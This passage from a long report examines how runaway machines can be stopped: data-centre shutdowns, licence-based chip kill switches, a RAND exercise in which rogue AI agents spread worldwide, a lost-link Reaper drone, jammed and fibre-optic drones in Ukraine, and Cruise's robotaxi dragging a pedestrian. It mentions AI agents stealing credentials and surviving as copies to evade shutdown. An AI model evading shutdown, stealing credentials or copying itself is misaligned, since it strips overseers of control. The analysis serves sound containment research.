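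Cutting the power stops every program in a data centre. To do this, officials need to know which data centre to target and have its operator's cooperation or a way to force entry. They also have to disable the backup batteries and generators, which keep the computers running when the grid fails. The shutdown also interrupts services for the data centre's other customers. The model's files remain on the disks, so somebody has to delete them or keep the computers off, and any copy in another building continues to run.

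Disconnecting the data centre from outside networks does less damage and lets investigators examine the programs before switching them off. But staff have to find every connection, including private cables and remote maintenance links. Customers who connect over those networks also lose access.

Both measures work on one site at a time, but large AI services use many computers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* explains that this is why no single plug exists. It also describes a more selective product, Agent Kill Switch from the Salesforce company MuleSoft, which can halt a single agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials that agents need. MuleSoft claims that the block holds even if an agent tries to evade it. That may be true of the credentials the product manages, but OpenAI's agents stole other credentials, which would keep working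 until their issuers revoked them.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 to build an off switch into AI chips. As Axios describes the plan, a chip would run only with a valid operating licence. The authority in charge could stop the chip by refusing to renew its licence, without having to find the building or persuade its owner.

The length of the licences would strongly affect how quickly the chips stopped. If each licence lasted 30 days and expiry dates were spread evenly, half the chips would still be running 15 days after the authority stopped renewing licences, and the last would stop on day 30. One-day licences would stop all the chips within a day, but every legitimate user would then need a renewal every day. If renewals came over the internet, an internet shutdown like the one Vermeer considers would also stop these chips, including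 those running the hunter/killer AI.

Licensing would also create new security risks, because anyone who got hold of the keys for signing licences could keep a rogue AI's chips running, and anyone who could block renewals could shut down other people's computers. CNAS accepts that existing versions of the technology would need to be made harder for sophisticated attackers to bypass, and that the countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate so that all such chips had the mechanism.

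Refusing to renew a licence has no effect on chips already sold without a built-in licence check. A software update could add a check, but whoever controls the computer could probably remove it. Governments would have to find the old chips and confiscate or disconnect them, or wait for them to wear out. Those chips can run some of the models in Palisade's experiment. Qwen3.6-27B achieved its 33 per cent on one A100, a processor that Nvidia introduced in 2020. A licence rule introduced now could eventually restrict the largest new models, which need thousands of recent chips, but small models could keep running on old ones for years.

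### The Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND has also studied how officials might respond if rogue agents controlled physical machines. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 participants played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president. Across the four runs, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

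At the start, a large cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents, whose motives are unknown, have spread through digital systems around the world and begun to take over factories.

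Before they knew this, participants spent much of their time trying to work out who was behind the attack, because the best responses to different culprits conflicted. They wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan, if China was responsible, but wanted China's help in locking down networks quickly if it was a rogue AI. Hugging Face had a milder version of this problem when it could not tell whose agents had attacked it.

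Participants thought some steps were worth taking whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. All four groups wanted to shut down machines that might be infected, but they doubted that the government could do it. Officials would first need to know which machines were in use across the country and which were vulnerable, and then work with the companies that made and operated them. Many of the robots might come from foreign manufacturers. Owners and neighbours may know where a particular robot is, but the government would still need to gather that information into a list.

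Stopping the machines would have dealt with only part of the threat, since the agents were also running in ordinary computer systems. To stop them there, participants suggested measures ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They were unsure how best to attack the agents, and many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications networks the government needed to organise its response.

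The exercises show what the participants wanted to do and what they thought they lacked, but did not test whether the measures would have worked, because no one played the AI trying to defeat them and the scenario simply stated that the agents had spread. RAND also wrote the scenario, supplied some participants and interpreted the notes. Still, the participants' doubts about shutting down machines are informative, because several had held senior government posts and would have known of a working plan if one existed.

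Participants also disagreed about what kind of shutdown switch the machines should have. A remote switch could reach many robots quickly, but it might not work on a robot that the agents had already taken over, so some participants wanted switches physically built into the machines. Two groups raised security and civil rights concerns about putting such switches in so many products. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) discusses rules for robots separately.

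If a switch works only by hand, someone has to reach each machine, and the nearest person will often be a civilian. In the two groups that discussed what to tell the public, some participants thought civilians might have to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines. Others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis. Neither group reached agreement.

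## The armed Reaper drone that lost its link in 2009

Participants in RAND's exercises doubted that a government could shut down dangerous machines across a whole country. In September 2009 the US Air Force had to stop just one, an armed drone over Afghanistan that no longer responded to its pilot. A fighter jet hit it with a missile before it could cross the border.

The drone was an MQ-9 Reaper, an uncrewed aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan, armed with Hellfire missiles and 500-pound bombs. It had an autopilot but no AI that could form plans, so the case is useful evidence about finding and stopping a machine that has lost its link, but not about one that tries to get away.

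### The morning of 13 September

The crew lost "positive control" of the Reaper during a combat mission, according to *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, a short U.S. Air Force statement. Harwood (2009), in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*, defines positive control as the ability to connect to the aircraft and send it commands. The Air Force said the drone stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace, so a crewed Air Force plane brought it down in a remote part of the north. It hit a mountainside at about 5:30 a.m. Kabul time, and the Air Force had no reports of injuries or damage to civilian property.

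A fuller account appeared in July 2010, after WikiLeaks released tens of thousands of classified reports from the war. *View Is Bleaker Than Official Portrayal of War in Afghanistan*, a New York Times article by Chivers, Gall and colleagues, describes a pilot at a base in the United States who repeatedly tried to regain control and got no response. As a last resort, commanders sent an F-15E fighter to shoot the Reaper down before it reached Tajikistan. Controllers on the ground picked an unpopulated area, and the fighter's missile destroyed the Reaper's engine. The satellite link then came back, too late to save the $13 million aircraft, but the controllers could steer it again and flew it into the mountain.

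So the Reaper was certain to come down because of the missile, and the restored link let people choose where. Chivers and colleagues don't explain why the link returned, and it may have been a coincidence.

None of these accounts gives the time at which the link failed, and they differ on the location. The Times article places the combat mission over southern Afghanistan, while StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2009), a weaker source, puts the loss in the west. The leaked report names Badakhshan, a province in the far north-east. If the link failed in the south, the Reaper flew several hundred kilometres with nobody in control. At around 300 km/h, that would have taken well over an hour, which would have left time to try gentler measures than shooting it down. An Air Force spokesman quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* said the order to fire came only after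 the crew had tried every option for regaining control.

The cause of the failure is still not public. The Air Force promised an investigation but does not appear to have published a report. Drone Wars UK's *Drone crash database*, which links to official investigations for many other crashes, has only a press report for this one.

### How a crew flies a drone on another continent

A Reaper's crew works in a ground control station, a room with flight controls and screens. *How drones are controlled* (Cuadra and Whitlock, 2014) describes two links between the station and the aircraft. The station sends commands by direct radio during take-off and while the drone is within line of sight. When the drone gets too far away, the station switches to a satellite, which relays commands to the aircraft and sends video and position reports back.

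Two crews often share a flight. On one mission in 2023, a team in Africa launched a Reaper and a crew in Ohio then took over, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024). The usual kind of communications satellite orbits about 36,000 km up, so a picture takes roughly a quarter of a second to reach a distant pilot, and the pilot's command takes as long to get back. One reason to have a local team is that this half-second delay matters more on a runway than high above the ground.

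A fault anywhere in this chain can cut the link. In July 2008 a power failure at a ground station in New Mexico disconnected three Predators, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, that were flying over Afghanistan. The Washington Post's *Over Afghanistan, drones that vanished without a trace* (2014) describes that case and several others. In Kuwait in 2020, a Reaper that had just landed lost its link after another crew tried to launch a drone on the same radio frequency. It left the runway and suffered catastrophic damage, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* (2021). An enemy can deliberately cause the same kind of interference by jamming, which is one reason some newer drones need no radio.

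A shared frequency could also let a stranger take control. After a Predator vanished in May 2009, a sergeant suggested to investigators that someone else using its frequencies might have taken it over or disabled its link. The investigators found no evidence of hacking.

### What the aircraft does by itself

Because links fail, crews store instructions in the aircraft for it to follow when it loses contact. A typical routine begins with a short wait, in case the interruption is brief. The drone may then climb to clear mountains and give its antenna a better line of sight. Next it can circle at a holding point or follow a stored route towards its base, where the local crew can take control by direct radio. If nobody restores contact, some aircraft can land automatically, while others circle until they run out of fuel and crash.

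A Reaper on a route home should have turned away from the Tajik border. The Air Force has not explained why this one kept going. A fault in the flight system could have stopped the return routine from starting, or the stored route could have been wrong.

Other drones have failed to follow their lost-link routines. One of the three Predators that lost their links in July 2008 should have returned to base automatically, but it disappeared from radar and searchers never found it. Investigators guessed that it had flown into dangerous weather, which a pilot with a working link might have avoided. The routine is least dependable when the fault that cuts the link also damages the aircraft. In 2015 a fuel leak caught fire on another Predator and damaged its electrical system, data link and flight controls, and the U.S. Air Force concluded that this damage had prevented it from flying its lost-link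 route.

A remotely controlled aircraft that loses its link can therefore keep flying, because its engine, fuel and autopilot are all on board, but its crew can no longer change what it does. The Reaper still had its weapons, though none of the accounts describes it firing any. A drone without its link also has to come down somewhere, unlike a program cut off from the network.

Some drones have a kind of kill switch for when they lose their link. In February 2009, an electrical failure left a Predator near Balad, Iraq, unable to receive commands. The drone then began a stored "flight termination routine" that shut down its engine and made it crash, without hurting anyone (Air Combat Command, *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report*, 2009). The routine worked because it didn't depend on a link, a fighter jet or a human decision.

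A drone that shut down its engine whenever it lost contact would be easy to contain but nearly useless. When three Predators lost their links in July 2008, the crew recovered two of them once the power came back. Shutting down their engines automatically would have destroyed both, and they would have fallen wherever they were. Waiting gives the link a chance to return, but a drone on the wrong course keeps getting further away.

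### Lost links in the crash records

The most detailed public count of crashes is still The Washington Post's *War zones*, from 2014, which draws on over 50,000 pages of accident reports and other records. It identifies 418 major crashes of US military drones worldwide between September 2001 and the end of 2013. Of these, 194 were Class A accidents, meaning they destroyed the aircraft or caused at least $2 million in damage. Crews had lost the link or had it disrupted in more than a quarter of the worst crashes.

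If "worst" means Class A, that makes at least 49 crashes. The US military had logged more than 4 million drone flight hours by then, so there was roughly one such crash for every 80,000 hours. This rate is imprecise because the hours may include smaller drones. A lost link also did not always cause the crash. The Predator that caught fire, for example, lost its link because it was already burning.

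The share of lost links that end in a crash would be more useful for judging containment, but it can't be calculated from the Post's count of accidents, which leaves out drones that briefly lose contact and then recover. The July 2008 power failure gives one loss out of three, which is far too few cases to generalise from.

The Post also gives Class A accident rates, which cover all causes:

| Aircraft and period | Class A accidents per 100,000 flight hours |
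|---|---|
| Predator, first dozen years | 13.7 |
| Predator, from 2009 | 4.79 |
| Reaper, five years to 2014 | 3.17 |
| F-16 fighter, five years to 2014 | 1.96 |
| F-15 fighter, five years to 2014 | 1.47 |

These rates may not include the Reaper that the fighter shot down. According to the magazine Guernica, the Air Force did not count it in its accident statistics.

Newer figures are less complete. Accidents destroyed or badly damaged 20 of the Air Force's large drones in 2015, its worst year up to then. HeraldNet's *More U.S. military drones crashing than ever as new problems emerge* describes a series of sudden electrical failures in Reapers during this period. From fiscal year 2009 to 2019, 34 MQ-9s were total losses, according to Air Force data in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Crash Caused by Faulty Engine Design*. Drone Wars UK's *MoD admits British Reaper drone written off after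 2021 crash* counts at least 20 crashes in 2023 of medium-altitude, long-endurance drones, the class that includes the Reaper. That count covers several countries and doesn't include flight hours, so it cannot show whether such drones have become safer since the Post's investigation.

### Why one fighter was enough

Commanders knew the Reaper's course well enough to send a fighter after it, though the accounts do not mention whether they followed it by radar or by its transponder, a device that broadcasts an aircraft's position. They could not have done that with the four armed Predators that vanished over Afghanistan between 2008 and 2011. In each case the satellite link failed, the transponder stopped and radar showed nothing. A transponder needs electricity, and most of these drones had no backup battery for it because of the extra weight, so one power failure could both cut the link and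 hide the aircraft.

Those Predators probably crashed soon after they disappeared, so nobody had to stop them, but their missiles were lying somewhere in a war zone. Even a large aircraft's wreck can be hard to find. In November 2009 another armed Predator disappeared 20 minutes after leaving Kandahar. Searchers gave up after two days, and five weeks later troops came across the wreckage seven miles from the base.

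The Reaper was also much slower than the jet. Suppose the drone was flying at 300 km/h and the fighter at 900 km/h, starting 200 km behind. The fighter would gain 600 km every hour and catch up in 20 minutes, so the interception would work only if the border was more than 100 km ahead of the drone when the chase began. In 2009 the fighter came from Bagram, an air base north of Kabul, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010).

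The Reaper could be brought down on empty ground. Military guidelines allowed pilots to crash a failing drone into a mountain, because this was considered safer than attempting a landing and risking a fall onto people. Pilots of drones with failing engines did this six times between 2006 and 2012. When a Predator's propeller broke over Jalalabad in August 2011, the crew didn't have that option. The drone fell on two housing compounds and started a fire, but by luck no one was hurt.

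The Air Force owned both the drone and the fighter and could open fire in that airspace. A company whose cargo drone stopped responding would have to persuade a government to act for it. Governments have since used force against their own drones. In 2016, coalition aircraft destroyed a Reaper that had crashed in Syria after its crew lost control, the Air Force announced in *Air Force MQ-9 Reaper Drone Crashed in Syria* (2016). The Drone Wars UK database also lists a Ukrainian Bayraktar TB2 shot down in Kyiv in May 2023 after its operators lost control.

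The Air Force lost an aircraft by stopping the Reaper, but the crash ended the problem. There was no second copy to find, unlike with OpenAI's research model.

The July 2008 power failure disconnected three aircraft at once, all of them either armed or capable of being armed. If they had all flown on in different directions, commanders would have had to track and intercept each one, and find a safe place for it to fall, before the first reached a border. A fault in software shared by a whole fleet could disconnect many more.

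## Drones under jamming in Ukraine

The Reaper lost its link through a fault. In Ukraine, the Russian and Ukrainian armies deliberately cut each other's links by jamming, which drowns out a radio signal with a stronger one. Jamming lets an outsider stop a machine without hitting it and without the owner's password or permission. Both armies have responded with drones that jamming can't stop, so the war shows what options an outsider still has when jamming fails, and how much control the owner keeps.

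Most of these machines are small. Pilots use camera drones such as the Mavic to look for targets. They then fly first-person-view (FPV) drones carrying explosives into the targets, steering by the drone's onboard video.

### What jamming does to a small drone

A radio-controlled drone receives commands from its pilot and sends video back. Many drones also use satellite signals to work out their position. A jammer transmits on the same frequencies, and its signal is often stronger because it is closer to the drone than the pilot is. The strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so if the pilot is 10 km from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 500 m from it, the jammer's signal is 400 times stronger at the drone, all else being equal. Directional antennas and rapid switching between frequencies help the pilot, but the drone still gets harder to control as it approaches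 a defended target.

The drone sends video back to the pilot, so a jammer has to overpower that signal at the pilot's antenna. An FPV pilot who can't see the video can't aim, even if the drone still responds to every command.

How a jammed drone behaves depends on what it can do without its operator. FPV drones need constant steering, and many cut their motors and fall when the commands stop. A camera drone usually follows a lost-link routine and hovers or flies home, but it needs a position fix to do either properly. If the jammer also blocks satellite signals, the drone may drift with the wind.

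False satellite signals can also send a drone in the wrong direction. WTOP News' *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026) distinguishes this technique, called spoofing, from jamming. A transmitter imitates a satellite, and if its signals make the drone calculate a position 5 km east of its true one, the autopilot will steer west to correct an error that doesn't exist. Spoofing works even on a drone that has no link to a pilot.

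Figures on how many drones jamming brings down are poor. *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo* (Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen, 2026) draws on meetings with 28 people in Kyiv in autumn 2025, including soldiers and officials. It describes reconnaissance and strike drones constantly dropping from the sky, and satellite navigation so unreliable that users call GPS dead. One front-line operator reported losing 15 Mavics on a single bad day. The Christian Science Monitor reported that in 2024 a Ukrainian official put the hit rate of most FPV units at 30 to 50 per cent, and as low as 10 per cent for new pilots, with jamming as the main problem.

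Satellite-guided rockets have also become less effective. Ukraine's armed forces told researchers that the share of successful hits with GMLRS, an American-made rocket, was nearly 70 per cent in 2022 but often about 8 per cent in 2025. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, which relays the figures from a study by the British think tank RUSI, attributes the fall to better Russian interception as well as electronic warfare, so jamming explains only part of it. Ukraine also has an incentive to report low hit rates, because they help show its suppliers that it needs more or better weapons.

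Jamming disrupts friendly radios and drones as well as the enemy's. It also takes control away from the drone's owner without giving it to anyone else, so a jammed drone may fall harmlessly in a field or fly on and hit something neither side chose.

### Putting the pilot on a cable

The simplest way to avoid jamming is to send commands and video through a cable, which a fibre-optic drone unwinds behind it as it flies. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mapping the MilTech War* that this leaves no radio link for an enemy to jam or spoof, and no radio signal to detect. The drone can fly along a trench or into a building and stay connected, but the cable makes it heavier, slower and harder to control. Russian models typically fly 10 to 25 km, with some reports of 50 or 65 km.

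The owner keeps full control as long as the cable holds. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, relays Ukrainian military reports from early 2026 of Russian "sleeper" drones that lie beside roads, still connected to their cables, until a target approaches. Their pilots can choose when, or whether, to strike.

An outsider can still break the cable. A commander of Ukrainian ground robots told Euromaidan Press (2025) that other drones sometimes sever the cable by flying across it. Most systems now carry a radio backup, according to the outlet. The backup lets the owner keep control after a break, but the enemy can jam its signal.

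How common such drones are depends on who is counting, and where:

| Source of the figure | Figure | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, mid-2025 | 15–20% of Russian FPV drones used fibre | Fights these drones |
| Alexey Chadayev, head of a Russian drone developer, September 2025 | Russia made over 50,000 a month | Promotes his industry |
| Tatarigami, a military analyst, 2026 | 60% of Russian FPV drones in certain key sectors | Analyst's estimate |
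| Ukraine's defence ministry, April 2026 | 374,000 received in 2025, and over 92% of that number again by April | Promoting its new purchasing system |

The first two figures come from RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise* and a later RBC-Ukraine report. The analyst's estimate appears in Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*, which also says that Russia launches 10,000 FPV drones a day. At that rate, 50,000 fibre-optic drones a month would be about 17 per cent of the total. This roughly fits the Ukrainian estimate, although the figures come from different dates. The 60 per cent could also be right if Russia concentrates these drones where they matter most.

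Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) gives ministry figures, covering only one purchasing agency, which imply that deliveries of fiber-optic drones rose from about 31,000 a month in 2025 to at least 86,000 a month in early 2026. In January, Ukraine's commander-in-chief said his side was still "catching up" with Russia, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026).

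Price may limit fibre-optic drones more than jamming does. The Kyiv Independent puts the cost of a 50 km spool of fibre at around $2,500, up from about $300, while a whole radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. Many pilots therefore still use radio. Kostiuk and colleagues overstate the effect of fibre when they claim in their summary that it made the electronic warfare race obsolete. Elsewhere they call its effect on jamming equipment partial, and Tenenbaum, who worked on both studies, co-wrote the description of drones constantly dropping from the sky.

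### Letting the drone finish alone

The other answer is to give the drone enough onboard guidance to finish its attack without a link to the pilot. The pilot flies the drone towards the target and selects it in the camera picture. Software then tracks the target in the picture and steers the drone towards it, even if jamming cuts off the pilot. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes other software that compares the view below with known landmarks, so the drone can navigate without satellites.

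These abilities are narrow. ISW (2025) points out that such drones still need an operator to identify the target, and generally some communication. A jammer can therefore still stop one before the pilot has selected a target, but it has to reach further out. If a jammer works up to 300 m away, a drone that locks on at 500 m has done so before the jammer can affect it. Delivering the same signal strength at 500 m would take 2.8 times the power, and at 1,000 m about 11 times.

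The best-known performance figures come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, for the think tank CSIS. According to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, she wrote that autonomous navigation over the final 100 to 1,000 metres raised drones' hit rate from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) quotes her as saying that one or two drones could often do the job of eight or nine.

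That second figure adds little, because it mostly follows from the first. A unit needs five to ten drones per hit on average at a hit rate of 10 to 20 per cent, and fewer than one and a half at 70 to 80 per cent. The gain is also smaller, though still large, if the starting point is the 30 to 50 per cent that the Ukrainian official gave in 2024, since the hit rate would then have roughly doubled.

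The equipment is cheap enough to spread widely. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports the developers' claim that their TFL-1 module can guide a drone through its last 400 to 500 metres under heavy jamming. According to Trench Art, such guidance came into large-scale use on FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

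Onboard guidance weakens the owner's control of a drone as well as an outsider's. A pilot connected by cable can turn the drone away on seeing at the last moment that the vehicle ahead is an ambulance, but if a radio link has failed, the drone continues to the target it was given. At 20 metres per second, it covers the last 100 to 1,000 metres in 5 to 50 seconds. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) describes a 20 km strike on "what appeared to be" a Russian tank. The pilot said the strike would have been impossible without the guidance. If he had misidentified the vehicle, the guidance would still have steered the drone into it.

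Jamming a drone after it has locked on only removes the pilot's last chance to call it off. Kostiuk and colleagues write that human operators in Ukraine keep control over lethal decisions. Operators do decide whether to attack, but they may not be able to reverse that decision.

| Drone | Can the owner call it off? | Can an outsider stop it by jamming? |
|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled | Yes, while the link works | Often |
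| Fibre-optic | Yes, while the cable holds | No, unless the cable breaks and the drone falls back on radio |
| Onboard guidance, locked on | Only if the link works and the software accepts the command | No |
| Long-range drone on a stored route | Only if it also has a working link | Not reliably, though false satellite signals may misdirect it |

A cable is clearly better than a radio link for an owner who wants to keep a drone within limits. Both are bad for everyone else, and the cable may be worse before an attack begins because it gives the enemy no radio signal to find and jam.

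### Strays in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland

Interference can change a long-range drone's course without stopping it. In 2026 Ukraine sent large numbers of these drones against Russian oil ports on the Baltic Sea, close to Estonia and Finland, and some ended up in NATO countries.

Within about 48 hours in March, one Ukrainian drone crashed in Lithuania, another exploded in Latvia and a third hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). Days later, another crashed in Finland with an unexploded warhead (Ta Nea, *Συναγερμός σε Εσθονία και Λετονία*, 2026). The incursions continued in November, when at least four drones entered the airspace of the Baltic states in a single night (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*,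 2026).

It is less certain whether Russian electronic warfare diverted the drones. Ukraine says it did, and Latvia's military said the same after one case in August. Lithuania's foreign minister accused Russia of redirecting the drones deliberately. All three governments would rather blame Russia than Ukrainian planning. Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, was more cautious in December. In ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026), he lists wrong settings, technical faults, and electronic or physical air defence as possible causes, and says nobody can explain with evidence why one drone crossed Lithuania and Latvia before reaching Estonia.

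Distance alone could explain some cases. Military Times reports that some targets lay up to 1,000 km from Ukrainian territory. Over that distance, an uncorrected one-degree heading error puts a drone about 17 km off course. Russia is known to jam and spoof satellite signals in the region, so electronic warfare probably diverted some of the drones. The evidence doesn't show which ones, or that Russia meant them to cross the border.

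Herem counts 39 drones that entered Estonia on 12 days. Six came down there, including one shot down by a fighter, and the other 33 left. On 19 May the Estonian military was already watching a drone when it crossed the border at around noon. A Romanian jet on a training flight destroyed it with one missile at 12:14 (Global News, *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace*, 2026). French jets shot down another drone over Latvia in June (Fakti.bg, *Over 12 days*), and an Italian Eurofighter shot one down over an unpopulated area in August (LBC, *Nato jets scrambled as alliance forced to shoot down 'Russian suicide drone'*).

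Jets often took off without firing. On 1 September, one drone flew towards the Estonian city of Narva but turned back before the border, and about half an hour later another entered south-eastern Estonia. Turkish jets were in the air, and neither drone crashed in Estonia, according to Myronyshena (2026) in *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*.

The drones were often harder to detect than to destroy. Estonia's radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently. When people found drone wreckage at Aakre in August, the air force could not tell when the drone had arrived. The drone that exploded in March appeared on Latvian radar only about ten minutes before impact.

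Nobody died in these incidents, but alerts in Latvia stopped trains and school exams, and the country's government fell in May over its handling of the drones. Ukraine apologised and offered experts to help protect Latvia's airspace. Estonia's previous defence minister asked Ukraine to keep its drones as far from NATO territory as possible, which an owner can most easily arrange before launch.

### Guns, nets and other drones

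When jamming fails, defenders have to block the drone or destroy it. Kostiuk and colleagues describe a shift in Ukraine towards mobile gun teams, infantry weapons, physical barriers and interceptor drones, which are cheap and hunt other drones. These methods work whether a pilot steers the drone through a cable or the drone steers itself using a locked-on image or a stored route.

Air defences can stop most of the drones in a large attack and still let enough through to cause damage. Herem says that Russia and Ukraine both stop up to 80 per cent of petrol-engined drones and a smaller share of jet-powered ones. According to the RUSI study, only about 10 per cent of Ukrainian strike drones reach their targets. The two figures are compatible because some drones crash or get lost. In May, according to the regional governor, Russian defenders shot down more than 60 drones during an attack on the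 port of Primorsk, but part of the port still burned. In the attack of 1 September they reportedly intercepted 38 across the region, but the port of Ust-Luga was damaged.

If defenders have a 90 per cent chance of stopping each drone, independently of the others, they have about a 0.2 per cent chance of stopping every drone in a group of 60. Even with a 99 per cent chance of stopping each drone, they would stop the whole group only slightly more than half the time.

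The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine says that the country's industry can make more than 8 million FPV drones a year, or about 22,000 a day. The council has reason to advertise that capacity, but Kostiuk and colleagues attribute over 70 per cent of front-line casualties in 2025 to drones, which suggests that many reach their targets.

Ukrainian troops hang nets to catch drones from Rubicon, an elite Russian unit, and also rely on armour and earthworks. Nets need no ammunition or warning, but they protect only the places where they are hung. Their continued use suggests that they help, though it doesn't show how often.

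Firing guns at drones is dangerous because rounds that miss fall back to the ground. Herem says gunners are not allowed to fire in certain directions, and that Estonia and Russia both avoid shooting towards each other, which makes drones near the border hard to hit. He estimates that keeping Estonia's existing air defences ready around the clock all year would take more than 1,000 people.

Missiles are accurate but expensive. Sweijs and colleagues put the price of each rocket used against Russian decoy drones over Poland in 2025 at $1.2 million. Using one such rocket to shoot down each of the 39 drones that entered Estonia would have cost nearly $47 million. Interceptor drones exist largely to lower that cost, but each still has to find and catch its target.

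Ukrainian forces also try to hit Russian drone pilots before they launch. This can stop many drones at once, and it works against drones that need no radio in flight. But armies have often found pilots by tracing their radio signals, and a pilot who controls a drone through a cable sends no radio control signal to trace.

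## Robotaxi fleets that stopped in traffic

Robotaxis, which are driverless cars that carry paying passengers, are much easier to stop than a drone that an army can't jam and has to catch or destroy. The companies that run them own the cars, know where each one is, and can order the whole fleet off the road. But a stopped car can block traffic, and moving it to a better spot means driving, which can be dangerous. In 2023 a robotaxi in San Francisco dragged an injured woman along the street while trying to pull over. Since then, large numbers of robotaxis have stopped in traffic in San Francisco and in the Chinese city of Wuhan.

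### Where a faulty car should stop

For a road vehicle, engineers call the safe state a minimal risk condition. Ideally the car is parked away from traffic with its hazard lights on, but how close it gets to that depends on which of its systems still work. Cruise, a robotaxi company that belonged mostly to General Motors (GM), ranked its cars' faults in five "degraded states". A report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator includes the list:

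| State | Fault | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless for now | Keeps working until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip, under stricter limits if needed, and returns to the depot |
| 3 | Driving ability at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road and waits for staff |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on a backup system, steers clear of places such as junctions, and waits for staff |
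| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane and waits for staff |

A car with a modest fault can stop in a good place, but a car with the worst fault stops in whatever lane it is in. It still stays upright, unlike many humanoid robots that lose power.

### How a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked only a quarter of a second before it hit her, which cut its speed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

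Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the crash for Cruise. It concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

Cruise's software based its response to a collision partly on its estimate of which side of the car had been hit. A frontal collision with a person should have led to an emergency stop, but the software classified this one as a side collision. That triggered a milder response called an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road to get away from traffic.

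The software got the side wrong because the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers, detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept it as a place to stop.

| Seconds after the car hit the woman | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.78 | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second |
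| 1.83 | It moves off to pull over, and later reaches 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | Traction control reacts as the woman's body resists the car's motion |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a degraded state, and the car begins an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The software never recognised that a person was under the car. The car stopped because one rear wheel was not turning in step with the others, and it might otherwise have gone further. Stopping in the lane immediately, the last resort on Cruise's list, would have been the right response.

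No one working remotely could have helped in under nine seconds. Cruise had remote staff in Arizona, and according to an employee's notes from its internal review, one of them saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated Cruise's response, could not interview those staff. Field workers reached the scene within 10 to 15 minutes. The first company-wide message to mention the dragging was sent at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash.

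California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. It accused the company of failing to disclose that the car had moved again. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's staff relied on a video to tell officials about the dragging and did not describe it aloud, even though a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* recounts that GM then shut down Cruise's robotaxi operations. The DMV could take the cars off the road with a written order, but it depended largely on Cruise for the information that would justify one.

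These findings come from firms that Cruise hired. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. Exponent worked from data that Cruise supplied. Exponent's account of the software errors is credible because it reflects badly on Cruise, but its finding that a human driver would probably also have hit the woman helps Cruise and so deserves more caution.

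### What Waymo's cars ask of remote staff

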